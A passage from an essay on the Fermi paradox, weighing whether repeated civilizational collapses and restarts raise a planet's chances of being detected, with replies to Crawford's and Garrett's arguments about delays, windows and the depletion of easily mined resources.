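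Repeated attempts also give outsiders more chances to detect a civilization. If each attempt is detectable for only a hundred years, a planet with 50,000 attempts is detectable for five million years in total. With Garrett's optimistic values, about 50,000 civilizations would be detectable in the galaxy now.

Crawford's premises about delays and windows don't establish that the chance of success is exactly zero unless delays have a minimum length and windows shrink below it. He would need both conditions to argue from a zero chance that the number of attempts doesn't matter.

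A better reply is that the attempts aren't independent. The first industrial civilization uses up the coal, oil and metal ores that are easiest to reach, so its successors may never get beyond windmills. In that case a planet might have only one real chance, and a single collapse could keep it from ever producing a visible civilization. But survivors could recycle metal from ruined cities and perhaps read about what went wrong. Without easily mined coal, they might also need thousands of years to repeat the progress of the last two centuries, which would give them much longer to respond to each new danger.
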